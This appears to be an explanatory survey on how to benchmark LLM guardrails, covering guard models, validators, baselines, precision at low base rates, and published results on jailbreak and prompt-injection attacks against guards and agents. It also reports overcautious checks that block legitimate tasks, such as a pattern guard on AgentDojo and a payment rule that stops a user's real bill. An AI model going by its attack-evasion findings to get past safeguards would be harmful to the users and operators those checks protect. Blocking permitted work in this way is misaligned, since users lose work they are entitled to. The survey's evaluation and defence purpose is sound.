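# Comparing guardrails and other safety checks for language models: which baselines a fair study should include

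## The decision a safety check makes, and how it is scored

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. A safety check is any mechanism that allows, blocks or withholds a request, a response or an action, or sends it to a person. Companies add these checks because training a model to refuse harmful requests works only part of the time. Checks range from lists of forbidden words to second language models that review the first one's work, and researchers keep proposing more. Anyone who claims that a new check is better has to measure it against other methods, called baselines.

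Weak baselines are an old problem in the neighbouring field of computer security. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors, including missing or limited baselines. Every paper had at least three of these errors.

### The path of a request

OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer asking a shop's support agent to cancel an order. An agent is a language model that can call tools, which are programs that act outside the conversation. The model receives the message and proposes calling the shop's cancellation tool with that order's number. The tool runs, its result goes back to the model, and the customer receives a final answer.

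A check can act at any of these steps. Before the model runs, a check can read the customer's message and the agent's other inputs. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists retrieved tool results and stored memory among the inputs that need checking. While the model runs, a check can read its activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces its output. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, note that this usually requires access to the model's internals, which rules it out for a model available only through a company's interface. After the model has run, a check can read the response, or the tool call before it executes. This takes longer because the check has to wait for the output, but it can catch a harmful result from an innocent-looking request.

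Developers can easily put a check in the wrong place. In OpenAI's software, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer, so neither examines an action, such as a cancellation, taken by an agent in the middle. OpenAI advises developers to attach the check to the tool instead. The check then runs before and after every call to that tool, and it can reject the call with a message or halt the whole run. Two studies that place the same classifier at different steps are therefore testing different safety checks.

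A check can take five actions once it has read its input. It can allow the case or block it. In Wang and colleagues' formal description, a fixed refusal replaces the response when a case is blocked. The check can also rewrite the text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA as saying that its guardrails can mask sensitive data in a request and let the rest through. *Carolina Guide* (2026), an assistant for questions about academic policy, corrects minor violations in a draft and rejects drafts with major ones. Finally, the check can withhold an answer, which is called abstention if the system is too unsure of the answer and refusal if a policy forbids it.

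The remaining action is to escalate to a person or to a check that uses more compute. In OpenAI's guide, the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the cancellation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a check on the model's activations that uses very little compute. It screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Because flagged exchanges are checked again instead of being refused immediately, more false alarms are acceptable at this first stage than in a check that blocks on its own.

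Most scoring measures allow only two outcomes, so a study has to state which of these actions count as catching a harmful case. *ToolContractGate* (2026), a check on tool calls with the verdicts allow, warn, review and block, detected all 35 unsafe test cases. Three of those detections were only warnings, so the check would have held back 32 calls.

The methods that later sections compare fall into seven families:

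- A guard model is a model that its makers trained to classify requests or responses as safe or unsafe.
- A validator is a fixed rule or executable test that an output must pass.
- A judge is a general language model with a prompt that tells it to assess a request, response or action against written criteria.
- Abstention means withholding an answer because the system is too uncertain or because the question has no answer.
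- Self-consistency means sampling one model several times and taking the most common answer.
- In debate, several model instances see one another's answers or arguments before a final decision.
- A disagreement gate stops or escalates a case when independent answers or verdicts differ.

### Counting hits and mistakes

To score any of these, a study needs a reference scorer: the human labels, program or model that settles which cases were in fact harmful. Set against those labels, each verdict falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a harmful case that the check stops, and a false positive (FP) is a harmless case that it stops. A false negative (FN) is a harmful case that it lets through, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless case that it lets through. Three measures follow from the counts:

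- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful cases that the check catches
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that it wrongly stops
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its blocks that are right

Recall depends on the harmful cases alone and the false positive rate on the harmless ones alone. Precision mixes the two groups, so it moves with their proportions even when the check stays the same. (A system that abstains needs a different pair, coverage and selective risk, which belong with abstention.)

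Many checks produce a score and block once it reaches a threshold. The resulting recall and false positive rate are the check's operating point, a definition also used in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026). A stricter threshold generally raises both recall and false positives. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measures this trade-off using one guard's saved predictions, which grade an agent's proposed actions by level. Blocking only at Level 4 let 19.63% of attacks succeed and wrongly blocked 3.55% of harmless episodes. Blocking from Level 2 upward cut successful attacks to 3.18% but raised wrongful blocks to 14.58%. Because changing the threshold alone had this effect on the same guard, a comparison between two checks has to deal with their thresholds first.

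A safety check can also score messages well but miss harmful ones because its threshold is badly placed. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. The firm ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for the study. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score ranked every harmful case above every harmless one, but its recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful cases. The usual summary of ranking quality is ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The service's ROC AUC was 1.000, so a reader who saw only that figure would have expected no misses.

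### Ten thousand requests

Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful, and its safety check has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The check blocks 180 of the 200 harmful requests and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. About 73% of the 670 blocked requests are therefore harmless.

Now put the same check through a test set in which half the requests are harmful.

| | 200 harmful of 10,000 | 5,000 harmful of 10,000 |
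|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 180 | 4,500 |
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 500 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 490 | 250 |
| Harmless requests allowed | 9,310 | 4,750 |
| Precision | 27% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.92 |

F1, which *TRACE* (2026) and many other benchmarks of guard models report, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It inherits the problem. With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and p for the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), the general formula is

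precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

At a base rate of 2%, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is very small. In the example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8% for even half of the blocks to be correct.

The 2% is an assumption, because nobody has a firm general figure and estimates depend heavily on what one counts. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations contain toxic user messages, depending on the detector. Toxicity here includes rudeness and insults, so it is a poor measure of harmful requests.

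Published results show how precision falls when harmful cases are rare. In *StepShield* (2026), which tests the detection of agents that go beyond what their users asked for, 8.1% of the cases were harmful, and a judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate reached a precision of about 60%. For social-engineering messages in English, Tuzhykov measured a precision of 95.7% on a balanced test set, but if 1% of messages were harmful, his conservative lower bound on the same service's precision was 8.3%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers one attack in a thousand interactions, where a defence that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs only 0.1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.4%. ROC AUC does not change with the base rate, so it does not reflect this drop in precision.

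A check with low precision can still be worth using. *Evaluating Deception* points out that a phone call before a large bank transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking a routine call would. Readers need the base rate behind any precision figure, and preferably a range of base rates. The formula also takes the false positive rate f as given, but a rate measured on easy test cases will not hold on real traffic that looks more like harmful traffic.

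### Floor baselines

In the example, the check gives the right verdict on 9,490 requests, an accuracy of 94.9%. A check that allows everything gets 98%, even though it offers no protection. A score therefore means little unless readers also know what a trivial method would have scored. Every study should include three such methods: the unguarded model, a check that blocks everything, and a check that blocks at random as often as the proposed one does.

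The unguarded model is an important baseline because most models refuse many harmful requests on their own. *MAS-Guard* (2026) calls this baseline "No-Guardrail" and leaves the agent's native safety behaviour in place. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a Claude model on 10,000 synthetic attack prompts with and without trained classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The guarded system therefore refused more than 95% of the attacks, but Claude alone refused 14%, so only the difference is due to the classifiers. With a more cautious model, the difference could be far smaller. If the model in the 10,000-request example refused 150 of the 200 harmful requests unaided, the check could stop at most 50 more, whatever its recall.

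*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a guard's refusals are easy to count separately from the model's, because a block replaces the model's response with a fixed string and no prompt can produce both kinds of refusal. In one of the paper's settings, a text guard blocked 28 to 30 prompts out of 100 and the two models behind it refused another 34 to 44, so the guard produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. Finding out how many of the blocked prompts the models would have refused anyway requires a matched run without the guard. That run also supplies the reference for delay, which Wang and colleagues define as the response time with the guard minus the response time without it.

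A check that blocks everything is the opposite baseline. It has perfect recall, a false positive rate of 100% and, in the example, a precision of 2%. *ActGov* (2026) notes that an agent defence that blocks all executions brings attack success close to zero but completes none of the user's tasks. Real checks can also prevent attacks by blocking too much. *CT0* (2026) compared guards on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works on a user's task while the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Without a guard, attackers reached their goal in 16 of 64 attacked episodes and the agent finished the user's task in 42. With a fixed pattern-matching guard, attackers never succeeded, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 tasks. That guard would rank first if the comparison measured only attack success. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) treats the harm that still gets through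 and the loss of usability, including delay, as separate quantities, and a study should report both.

Random blocking is the minimum baseline a check should beat, and the easiest to overlook. The check in the example blocks 6.7% of all requests. A random check at that rate would catch about 13 of the 200 harmful requests, compared with 180 for the actual check, and would block about 657 harmless ones. In general, a random check's expected recall and false positive rate both equal its blocking rate, and its expected precision equals the base rate, so published results can be quickly compared with random blocking. *StepShield* also tested a pattern-based guard with 86% recall and a 78% false positive rate. The guard flagged about 79% of all cases, so a random check at the same rate would have had an expected recall of 79%. The guard's precision was 8.9%, only slightly above the 8.1% of cases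 that were harmful.

The random baseline doesn't need to be run on recorded cases, because the formula gives its expected result. *Precision on Demand* (2026) uses the baseline this way for a different kind of gate, which switches a small model to more exact arithmetic at uncertain steps. The paper also reports that its live random control never ran. A live random baseline matters more for an agent, because blocking one step changes what the agent does next, and no formula accounts for that change.

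These floors are the minimum a study should include. Arp and colleagues also recommend comparing any complicated proposal with simple models and with methods that involve no learning.

### Comparing mechanisms and comparing products

A study may ask which mechanism is better, for example whether a judge catches more than a guard model, or it may ask which finished product is better, as a company does when choosing one. To compare mechanisms, a researcher changes one part and holds the rest fixed, including the backbone (the language model a method is built on). To compare products, the researcher tests each as its maker ships it, with its own model, prompts and default threshold, because that is what the buyer gets.

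Tuzhykov's study belongs to the second kind. New releases of the service came out almost daily while he worked, so he tied his results to a single release identifier. Even then, 3.2% of cases received a different decision in at least one of three runs. The vendor's published description covers a different version. The results give a buyer useful figures for one release in October 2026, but they don't show which part of the system produced them.

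Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, compared specialist guard models and moderation services with general models given a classification prompt. It published the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes guard models, and states that it did the analysis independently. A buyer can use such a ranking, but it cannot show that training a specialist model beats prompting a general one, because the entries differ in other ways too. Artificial Analysis also wrote the prompt for the general models itself and calls those entries exploratory.

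Anthropic's account of its newer classifiers includes results for a single mechanism and for a whole system. When Anthropic replaced separate checks on input and output with one classifier that reads each output together with its input, successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half and compute use rose by 50%. This is evidence about the mechanism, although it comes from the developer. The finished system also included the low-compute first stage and other changes. Over one month of real traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the original system. That figure reflects all the changes together, so a developer who copied only the new classifier would have no reason to expect the same result.

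## Guard models: trained classifiers of requests and responses

Developers usually build a guard model by fine-tuning a fairly small language model on texts labelled safe or unsafe. Many guard models are free to download, so a study of a new safety check should almost always include some. Choosing which ones to run, and with what settings, is harder because published rankings contradict one another.

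### From text to verdict

A guard typically receives a list of hazard categories, the text to judge, and instructions for formatting its answer. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reprints the prompt that NVIDIA supplies with Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B. (8B means eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.) The prompt lists 23 categories, including violence, fraud, profanity and unauthorized advice, followed by the conversation. The guard must then rate the user's message "safe" or "unsafe", rate the assistant's response if there is one, and name any category violated.

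Like any language model, the guard writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token it computes a probability for every token it knows. At the position where the rating belongs, almost all of the probability normally falls on "safe" and "unsafe", and a developer can turn those two numbers into a score:

s = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

The guard can then run at any threshold, but many studies simply have it output the more probable label, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. If a guard gives a message a probability of 0.3 for "unsafe" and 0.6 for "safe", s is 0.33 and the message passes. With a threshold of 0.3, the guard would have blocked it.

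Some guards produce scores directly. DuoGuard, with half a billion parameters, outputs a separate probability for each of 12 risk categories. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) counted a text as unsafe if any of the 12 exceeded 0.5. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Whoever runs it has to decide whether to let controversial texts through, which works like setting a coarse threshold.

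A guard's score of 0.8 means an 80% probability that the text is harmful only if the score is calibrated. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no clear evidence that the token probabilities of guards are calibrated. A researcher can still use an uncalibrated score by running the guard on harmless examples, finding the threshold at which it wrongly blocks 1% of them, and using that threshold in the study. Hosted services such as Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail often return no score, so Kang and colleagues compared all their guards on final verdicts alone.

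### Fixed categories, supplied policies and reasoning

Guards differ in where their categories come from. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 14 built-in hazard categories, so developers can use it without writing their own. But a product's rules may not match the guard's. For instance, a shop may not want its assistant to recommend a competitor's products, which a list of hazards does not cover.

Other guards take a policy as input at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy, IBM's Granite Guardian a criterion, and Google's ShieldGemma a guideline. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that separates requests for harmful help from harmless mentions of a sensitive topic and gives six worked examples. The guideline Artificial Analysis used for ShieldGemma covers more than the four kinds of harm Google advertises. A score for such a guard therefore measures the guard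 and the policy together. A study that uses one as a baseline should publish the policy and put as much effort into it as into the instructions for its own method.

A third design generates reasoning before the verdict. GuardReasoner always does this, while Granite Guardian 4.1 and NVIDIA's newer guards can run with or without it. Reasoning helps with requests whose purpose is disguised. But it takes longer, and reasoning guards can lose recall at strict thresholds.

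Artificial Analysis' selection is a reasonable guide to what a 2026 study should consider:

| Guard | Maker | Categories in the test | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard Gen 8B | Alibaba | built in | no |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta | built in | no |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | built in | optional |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and 120B | OpenAI | supplied policy | yes |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | IBM | supplied criterion | optional |
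| omni-moderation | OpenAI (hosted service) | built in | no |

PolyGuard 8B and YuFeng-XGuard 8B also belong on the list because they led the *TRACE* benchmark described below. WildGuard and ShieldGemma date from 2024 and are useful mainly for comparison with earlier papers. One strong guard with built-in categories and one that takes a policy as input would cover the main designs, so a study doesn't need to run all of these. Researchers should check for newer releases before finalizing the list.

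An outdated version of a guard model is a weak baseline. On the prompts in *TRACE*, the first Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.40, while the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 had 0.73. A new method could beat the first version by a wide margin and still perform worse than most current guards.

### The 2025 systematization

Before these comparisons, Wang and colleagues tried to bring order to the whole field of guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They sort guardrails along six dimensions:

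- the stage at which the guardrail acts: before, during or after the model's run
- the technique: rules, a statistical model or classifier, or a large language model
- the unit it examines: single tokens, a whole prompt or response, or the whole conversation
- whether it only inspects the input or also alters it, for example by paraphrasing
- whether it works on a model whose internals are closed
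- whether it gives reasons for its verdict

For someone comparing mechanisms, the list is a reminder of how many things have to be held fixed.

Their evaluation measures security with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that end in a harmful response, and the pass rate is the share that the guardrail lets through. It measures efficiency by added delay and added GPU memory, and utility by the false positive rate on harmless prompts. The two security rates can differ widely because the protected model refuses many attacks unaided. Across nine kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 23.7% of attacks succeeded with no guardrail. When the first Llama Guard checked the prompts, it let 70.4% of attacks through, but only 22.7% of all attacks succeeded, one percentage point fewer than with no guardrail.

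GuardReasoner did best on security. When it read prompts, 13.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.3% for WildGuard. But GuardReasoner used the most memory and added one of the longest delays, while most of the others added half a second or less. The strongest multi-turn attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against nearly all the guardrails.

Wang and colleagues then combined the five measures into one ranking by rescaling each to between 0 and 1 and averaging them. Prompt Guard, a very small classifier from Meta, came first although it let 59.7% of attacks through. GuardReasoner, applied to prompts, came last, below a filter that let 95.8% through. Delay and memory make up two fifths of the average, so a fast method that uses little memory can score well even if it stops few attacks. Wang and colleagues write that the best choice depends on the deployment. A study should report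 the measures separately, or set limits on delay, memory and false alarms and compare security among the methods that meet them.

### Three large comparisons of guards

Harsh and colleagues at the AI company Domyn tested 14 open guards on 79,331 prompts, of which 43,393 counted as harmful. They merged four public datasets (HarmBench, StrongREJECT, BeaverTails and RealToxicityPrompts) and kept material in eight categories, such as violence, harassment and profanity. Qwen3Guard 4B had the highest recall, 84.0%, followed by NVIDIA's Nemotron guard at 77.3% and WildGuard at 73.8%. Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3% of the harmful prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B caught 24.9%.

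These results look weaker when compared with a floor baseline. Because 54.7% of the prompts are harmful, a check that blocks everything would have an F1 of 0.71, and eight of the 14 guards scored lower. The order at the top also depends on the measure. Qwen3Guard is just behind Nemotron on F1 (0.756 to 0.761) but fifth on accuracy. The paper also lists a ROC AUC for each guard, but each figure equals the average of recall and the share of safe prompts allowed, which is what ROC AUC reduces to when a guard gives only yes-or-no answers. The figures therefore don't show how the guards would compare at other thresholds.

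To build the benchmark Poly-Guard (unrelated to the guard model PolyGuard), Kang and colleagues extracted over 1,000 safety rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. For each rule, language models wrote examples that break it and then harmless counterparts on the same subject. This makes the test hard because a guard cannot succeed by reacting to the topic.

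None of the 19 guards did well in every area. Granite Guardian 3B led in finance with an F1 of 0.90, but no guard scored above 0.64 on code generation. Llama Guard 4 ranged from 0.84 on cybersecurity to 0.05 on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. A company that chose a guard by its average score could easily get one that misses nearly everything in its field. The guards also tended to miss harm more often than they raised false alarms. On social media content, their average precision was 70% and their average recall 48%. When attackers adapted their text to the guards, the five strongest guards reversed 20% to 93% of their previously correct verdicts.

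*TRACE* labels the prompt, the reasoning and the response separately, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can contain harmful detail even when the final response is a refusal. The benchmark contains 5,000 complete sets of prompt, reasoning and response, which four reasoning models produced from 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Two of these models had been altered so that they seldom refuse. Three large language models labelled each part by majority vote. Humans labelled a part only if none of the models in the majority could support its label with an exact quotation.

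The 18 guards had an average F1 of 0.76 on prompts, 0.66 on reasoning and 0.71 on responses. PolyGuard 8B scored highest on prompts (0.91), and YuFeng-XGuard 8B scored highest on reasoning (0.84) and responses (0.86). WildGuard scored 0.86 on prompts but only 0.60 on reasoning, so a good result on one kind of text doesn't reliably predict a good result on another.

Part of the drop in F1 between prompts and reasoning occurs because F1 falls when a smaller share of the texts is unsafe. In *TRACE*, 57% of the distinct prompts are unsafe, compared with 46% of the reasoning texts. A guard with the same 90% recall and 10% false positive rate on both would score 0.91 on the prompts and 0.89 on the reasoning texts. WildGuard's drop is much too large for this effect to explain. The effect also doesn't explain the gap between reasoning and responses, because their unsafe shares are almost the same.

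Two features of *TRACE* may favour particular guards. Its unsafe prompts come from the S-Eval dataset, and several of that dataset's creators also worked on YuFeng-XGuard. One of the three labelling models, Qwen3.5-Plus, comes from the company that makes Qwen3Guard. A study that depends on a narrow lead by either guard should check it on other data, though neither connection shows that the scores are wrong.

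### Why the rankings conflict

The results for six guards differ considerably between comparisons. Harsh and colleagues do not report false positive rates, but readers can calculate these rates from the recall, the precision and the number of safe prompts.

| Guard | Recall, Harsh and colleagues | False positive rate, same test | F1 on prompts, *TRACE* | F1 in finance, Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
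| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84% | 46% | 0.88 | not tested |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77% | 31% | 0.86 | not tested |
| WildGuard 7B | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 12% | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% | 0.87 | not tested |

(The confusion matrices that Harsh and colleagues print give different false positive rates for every guard except Qwen3Guard; for Llama Guard 4 the figure would be about 27%. The rates above agree with the paper's own accuracy figures, and the matrices do not.)

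The largest disagreement is over gpt-oss-safeguard, which came 13th of 14 in one test and sixth of 18 in the other. The main cause is that the tests count different things as harmful. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments, supplies 73% of the harmful cases in the 14-guard study. An automated toxicity scorer gave each fragment seven scores, and the study counted a fragment as harmful if any score exceeded 0.5. Most of these cases are rude, threatening or obscene, and few ask for anything. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 20% of them, but it caught 81% of the cases in HarmBench and 83% in StrongREJECT, which both consist of requests for harmful help. The unsafe prompts in *TRACE* are also mostly requests, which is consistent with its high score there.

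A guard model's categories also affect what it catches. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, whose categories include profanity, caught 85% of the profane texts, while ShieldGemma, whose four categories do not, caught 14%. A matching category does not guarantee detection, since ShieldGemma covers harassment but caught only 17% of it. Guard models can differ as much in their category definitions and thresholds as in their lists of categories.

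The labels are another problem. RealToxicityPrompts splits each text into a prompt and a continuation. Harsh and colleagues averaged the toxicity of the two to decide whether a case was harmful, but they say they tested only the prompts. If the guards did not read the continuations, some of their "errors" were correct verdicts on the text they were given.

Settings explain other conflicts between studies. GuardReasoner came tenth in Harsh and colleagues' 14-guard study, although it had the lowest attack success rate in Wang and colleagues' tests. Harsh and colleagues used a simplified prompt that asks for a one-word answer, which removes the reasoning GuardReasoner was trained to do. Their result is fair for that configuration but is a poor measure of GuardReasoner itself. ShieldGemma blocked too many harmless texts in *TRACE* but was among the most permissive guards in the 14-guard study.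 Different guidelines could produce this reversal, since ShieldGemma answers yes or no on whether a text violates the guideline it is given.

Artificial Analysis avoided several of these problems. It ran each guard the way its maker documents, published every prompt, and reported recall separately from the share of safe content allowed. The test used 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Of these, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, which contains real messages to a chatbot, 1,699 from WildGuardTest, and 450 from XSTest, which contrasts dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound similar. In a separate test, it timed the guards on 450 prompts, sent one at a time. All the guards ran on similar hardware except omni-moderation, which Artificial Analysis had to reach through OpenAI's service.

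NVIDIA, the partner in this work, made four of the 15 models tested. The published prompts let others check the settings, but someone without a stake in the result should repeat the test. WildGuardTest and WildGuard both come from the institute Ai2, which could give WildGuard an advantage. The headline figure is hard to interpret because it averages F1 over datasets with very different shares of harmful prompts. A check that blocks everything would have an F1 of about 0.13 on ToxicChat and 0.62 on XSTest.

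Two of the comparisons also conclude, on thin evidence, that larger guards are no better than smaller ones. Harsh and colleagues say that recall falls as size increases, but their correlation is slightly positive (r = 0.21) and not statistically significant, and their 14 guards differ in much besides size. Kang and colleagues used a better method, comparing guards within a family, and found that the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 outscored the 8B version on average by 0.49 to 0.42. But the 1B version's F1 and recall are close to 0.5 in every domain, and half of the cases are harmful, so random guessing would score about the same. The 8B version probably scored lower because it flagged too few cases. In *TRACE*, the larger version scored higher on prompts in all five families with more than one size, though the difference was negligible for YuFeng-XGuard. A study that runs only the smallest member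 of a family should not present it as the family's best.

### Recall and the price of false alarms

Harsh and colleagues argue that recall is the primary metric for guards because missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. They therefore count Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, which raised its recall from 46.8% to 84.0% and moved it from tenth place to first. They consider the higher recall worth the extra false alarms.

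The false positive rates make the price visible. Counting controversial texts as unsafe raised the rate from about 7% to 46%. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful, the two settings would give:

| Controversial texts | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| allowed | 94 | about 680 |
| blocked | 168 | about 4,510 |

The second setting catches 74 more harmful requests and blocks about 3,800 more harmless ones, or roughly 50 for each extra catch. In general, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, and let Δr and Δf be the increases in recall and in the false positive rate. The stricter setting is worth choosing if

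cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − p)·Δf / (p·Δr)

The right-hand side is about 51 when p is 2%, but only 0.9 on the benchmark, where p is 54.7%. The trade therefore seems to have almost no downside in the study, but it would have a large one in a product with few harmful requests.

The rate in ordinary use would probably be lower than 46%. About 79% of the prompts that count as safe have toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5, just under the cutoff, so flagging them may be defensible. But Qwen3Guard with the stricter setting also flagged about a quarter of the prompts that scored 0.3 or lower.

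Some systems can accept many wrongful blocks. Missing one request for help with a weapon capable of mass casualties could be far worse than 50 wrongful blocks, and a guard's mistakes do less damage if it only passes cases to a second check. Artificial Analysis suggests favouring recall in clinical tools and child safety, and letting safe content through on social platforms and in creative tools. As a general rule, though, recall is informative for ranking guards only at a stated false positive rate, because otherwise a check that blocks everything would come first.

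Compared that way, Qwen3Guard still does better than gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4 in the 14-guard data. With controversial texts allowed, it has about the same false positive rate as gpt-oss-safeguard but catches 47% of the harmful cases, while gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25%. It also has a lower false positive rate than Llama Guard 4 and catches more harmful cases. Harsh and colleagues' data therefore support their preference for Qwen3Guard over those two, even though their argument from recall is unsound.

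### One guard at two stages

A guard's error rates also depend on whether it reads the prompt alone or together with the model's response. Wang and colleagues tested WildGuard both ways on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of the prompts when it read them alone, but less than 5% when it also read the responses. This is probably because a harmless answer makes it clear that an alarming question was harmless too.

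A guard's ability to catch attacks also depends on the stage at which it runs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on agents that carry out household tasks in a 3D simulator. It kept the agent and its surroundings the same and inserted each guard at one of several points. Averaged over five kinds of attack, Llama Guard 3 Vision failed to intervene in 40% of unsafe episodes when it read the instruction before the agent planned, and in 44% when it read the finished plan before the agent acted.

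The differences between stages are much larger for individual attacks than in the averages. Against one kind of attack, the guard missed 15% of episodes at the instruction stage and 41% at the planning stage. Against another, which reworded the request to sound harmless, it missed 67% at the instruction stage and 48% at the planning stage. A plan can reveal a danger that the wording conceals, which would explain the lower miss rate on plans for this attack. Adding the agent's camera image to the instruction also raised the average miss rate from 40% to 54%. If a study runs its own check on plans and the baseline guard on instructions, its results will combine these effects with any difference between the checks. Running the guard at both stages avoids this problem.

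### Do simple classifiers still compete?

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 defences on a wide range of malicious and harmless datasets. Results varied considerably with the style of jailbreak. On data unlike that used to develop the defences, simple baselines were competitive with many of the most advanced methods. This suggests that some elaborate defences had learned to recognise particular attacks and had little advantage once the attacks changed.

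It is unclear whether that is still true, because none of the later comparisons described here repeats the test of simple and advanced defences on unfamiliar data. They do show that some simple methods now perform far worse than advanced ones. The filter that let through 95.8% of attacks in the 2025 systematization flags only text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it misses any attack written in normal prose. EthicalEye, a classifier with 270 million parameters, caught 92% of profanity in the 14-guard study but 7% of the requests in HarmBench.

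Small guards trained on broader data have performed better. In *TRACE*, the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.85 on prompts, 0.03 below the 8B version. This result comes from one dataset, and guards of all sizes can lose accuracy on prompts unlike those they were trained on. A researcher who proposes a trained check can test the 2024 finding with little extra work by training a simple classifier on the same examples and running both on data that neither was trained on.

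## Validators: fixed rules and executable checks

A guard model learns its criterion from labelled examples, and nobody can read that criterion off its parameters. A validator applies a criterion that someone has written down. The same input always gets the same verdict, and anyone who reads the rule can work out the verdict in advance. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define such a check on an agent's tool calls, which they call a gate, as a function:

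g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The function calls no language model and changes no data, so a study needs to run it only once on recorded cases. A live agent will still behave differently from run to run.

### From patterns to tests

Pattern and keyword rules check a text for forbidden strings or for matches to regular expressions, which are formulas that describe sets of strings. The first example in Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) checks each user message against one regular expression. Patterns suit text with a fixed syntax, such as computer commands, better than ordinary prose, where a person can phrase the same request in many ways. Even for commands, patterns cover only what their developers thought of. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 regular expressions on written examples of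 agent actions. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that had been used to tune or extend them. They missed 52.9% in a third collection, which covered cloud systems and other subjects that the rules did not target.

An output schema lists the fields an output must contain and the type of each, such as a rating that must be a whole number from 1 to 5. It checks only the output's form, so a wrong rating in the right format passes. The software's response to a failed check also matters. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that collected a model's ratings of code and silently filled in a 3 whenever a rating was missing. An automated search for better instructions then replaced the rating criteria with a placeholder, and the model stopped producing ratings. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because a constant 3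 was closer to the human scores than the model's real ratings. If the program had rejected outputs without ratings, the fault would have been obvious.

Permission rules decide which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. In *Agentao* (2026), software for running agents, they return allow, deny or prompt (ask for confirmation). Some permission rules also depend on earlier events. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a banking agent may pay only recipients whom the user has named or the account has paid before. This and related rules cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 46.5% to zero. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of tasks instead of 79.2%, though with only 16 tasks this drop could be chance. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The recipient's account number appears only in that file, so the rule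 blocks the legitimate payment just as it would block an attacker's.

A database check compares a proposed action with stored records. Reddy and colleagues tested four such gates on the airline tasks of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers under a written policy. The airline tools carry out many changes that the policy forbids, without reporting an error. The gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that they did not repeat.

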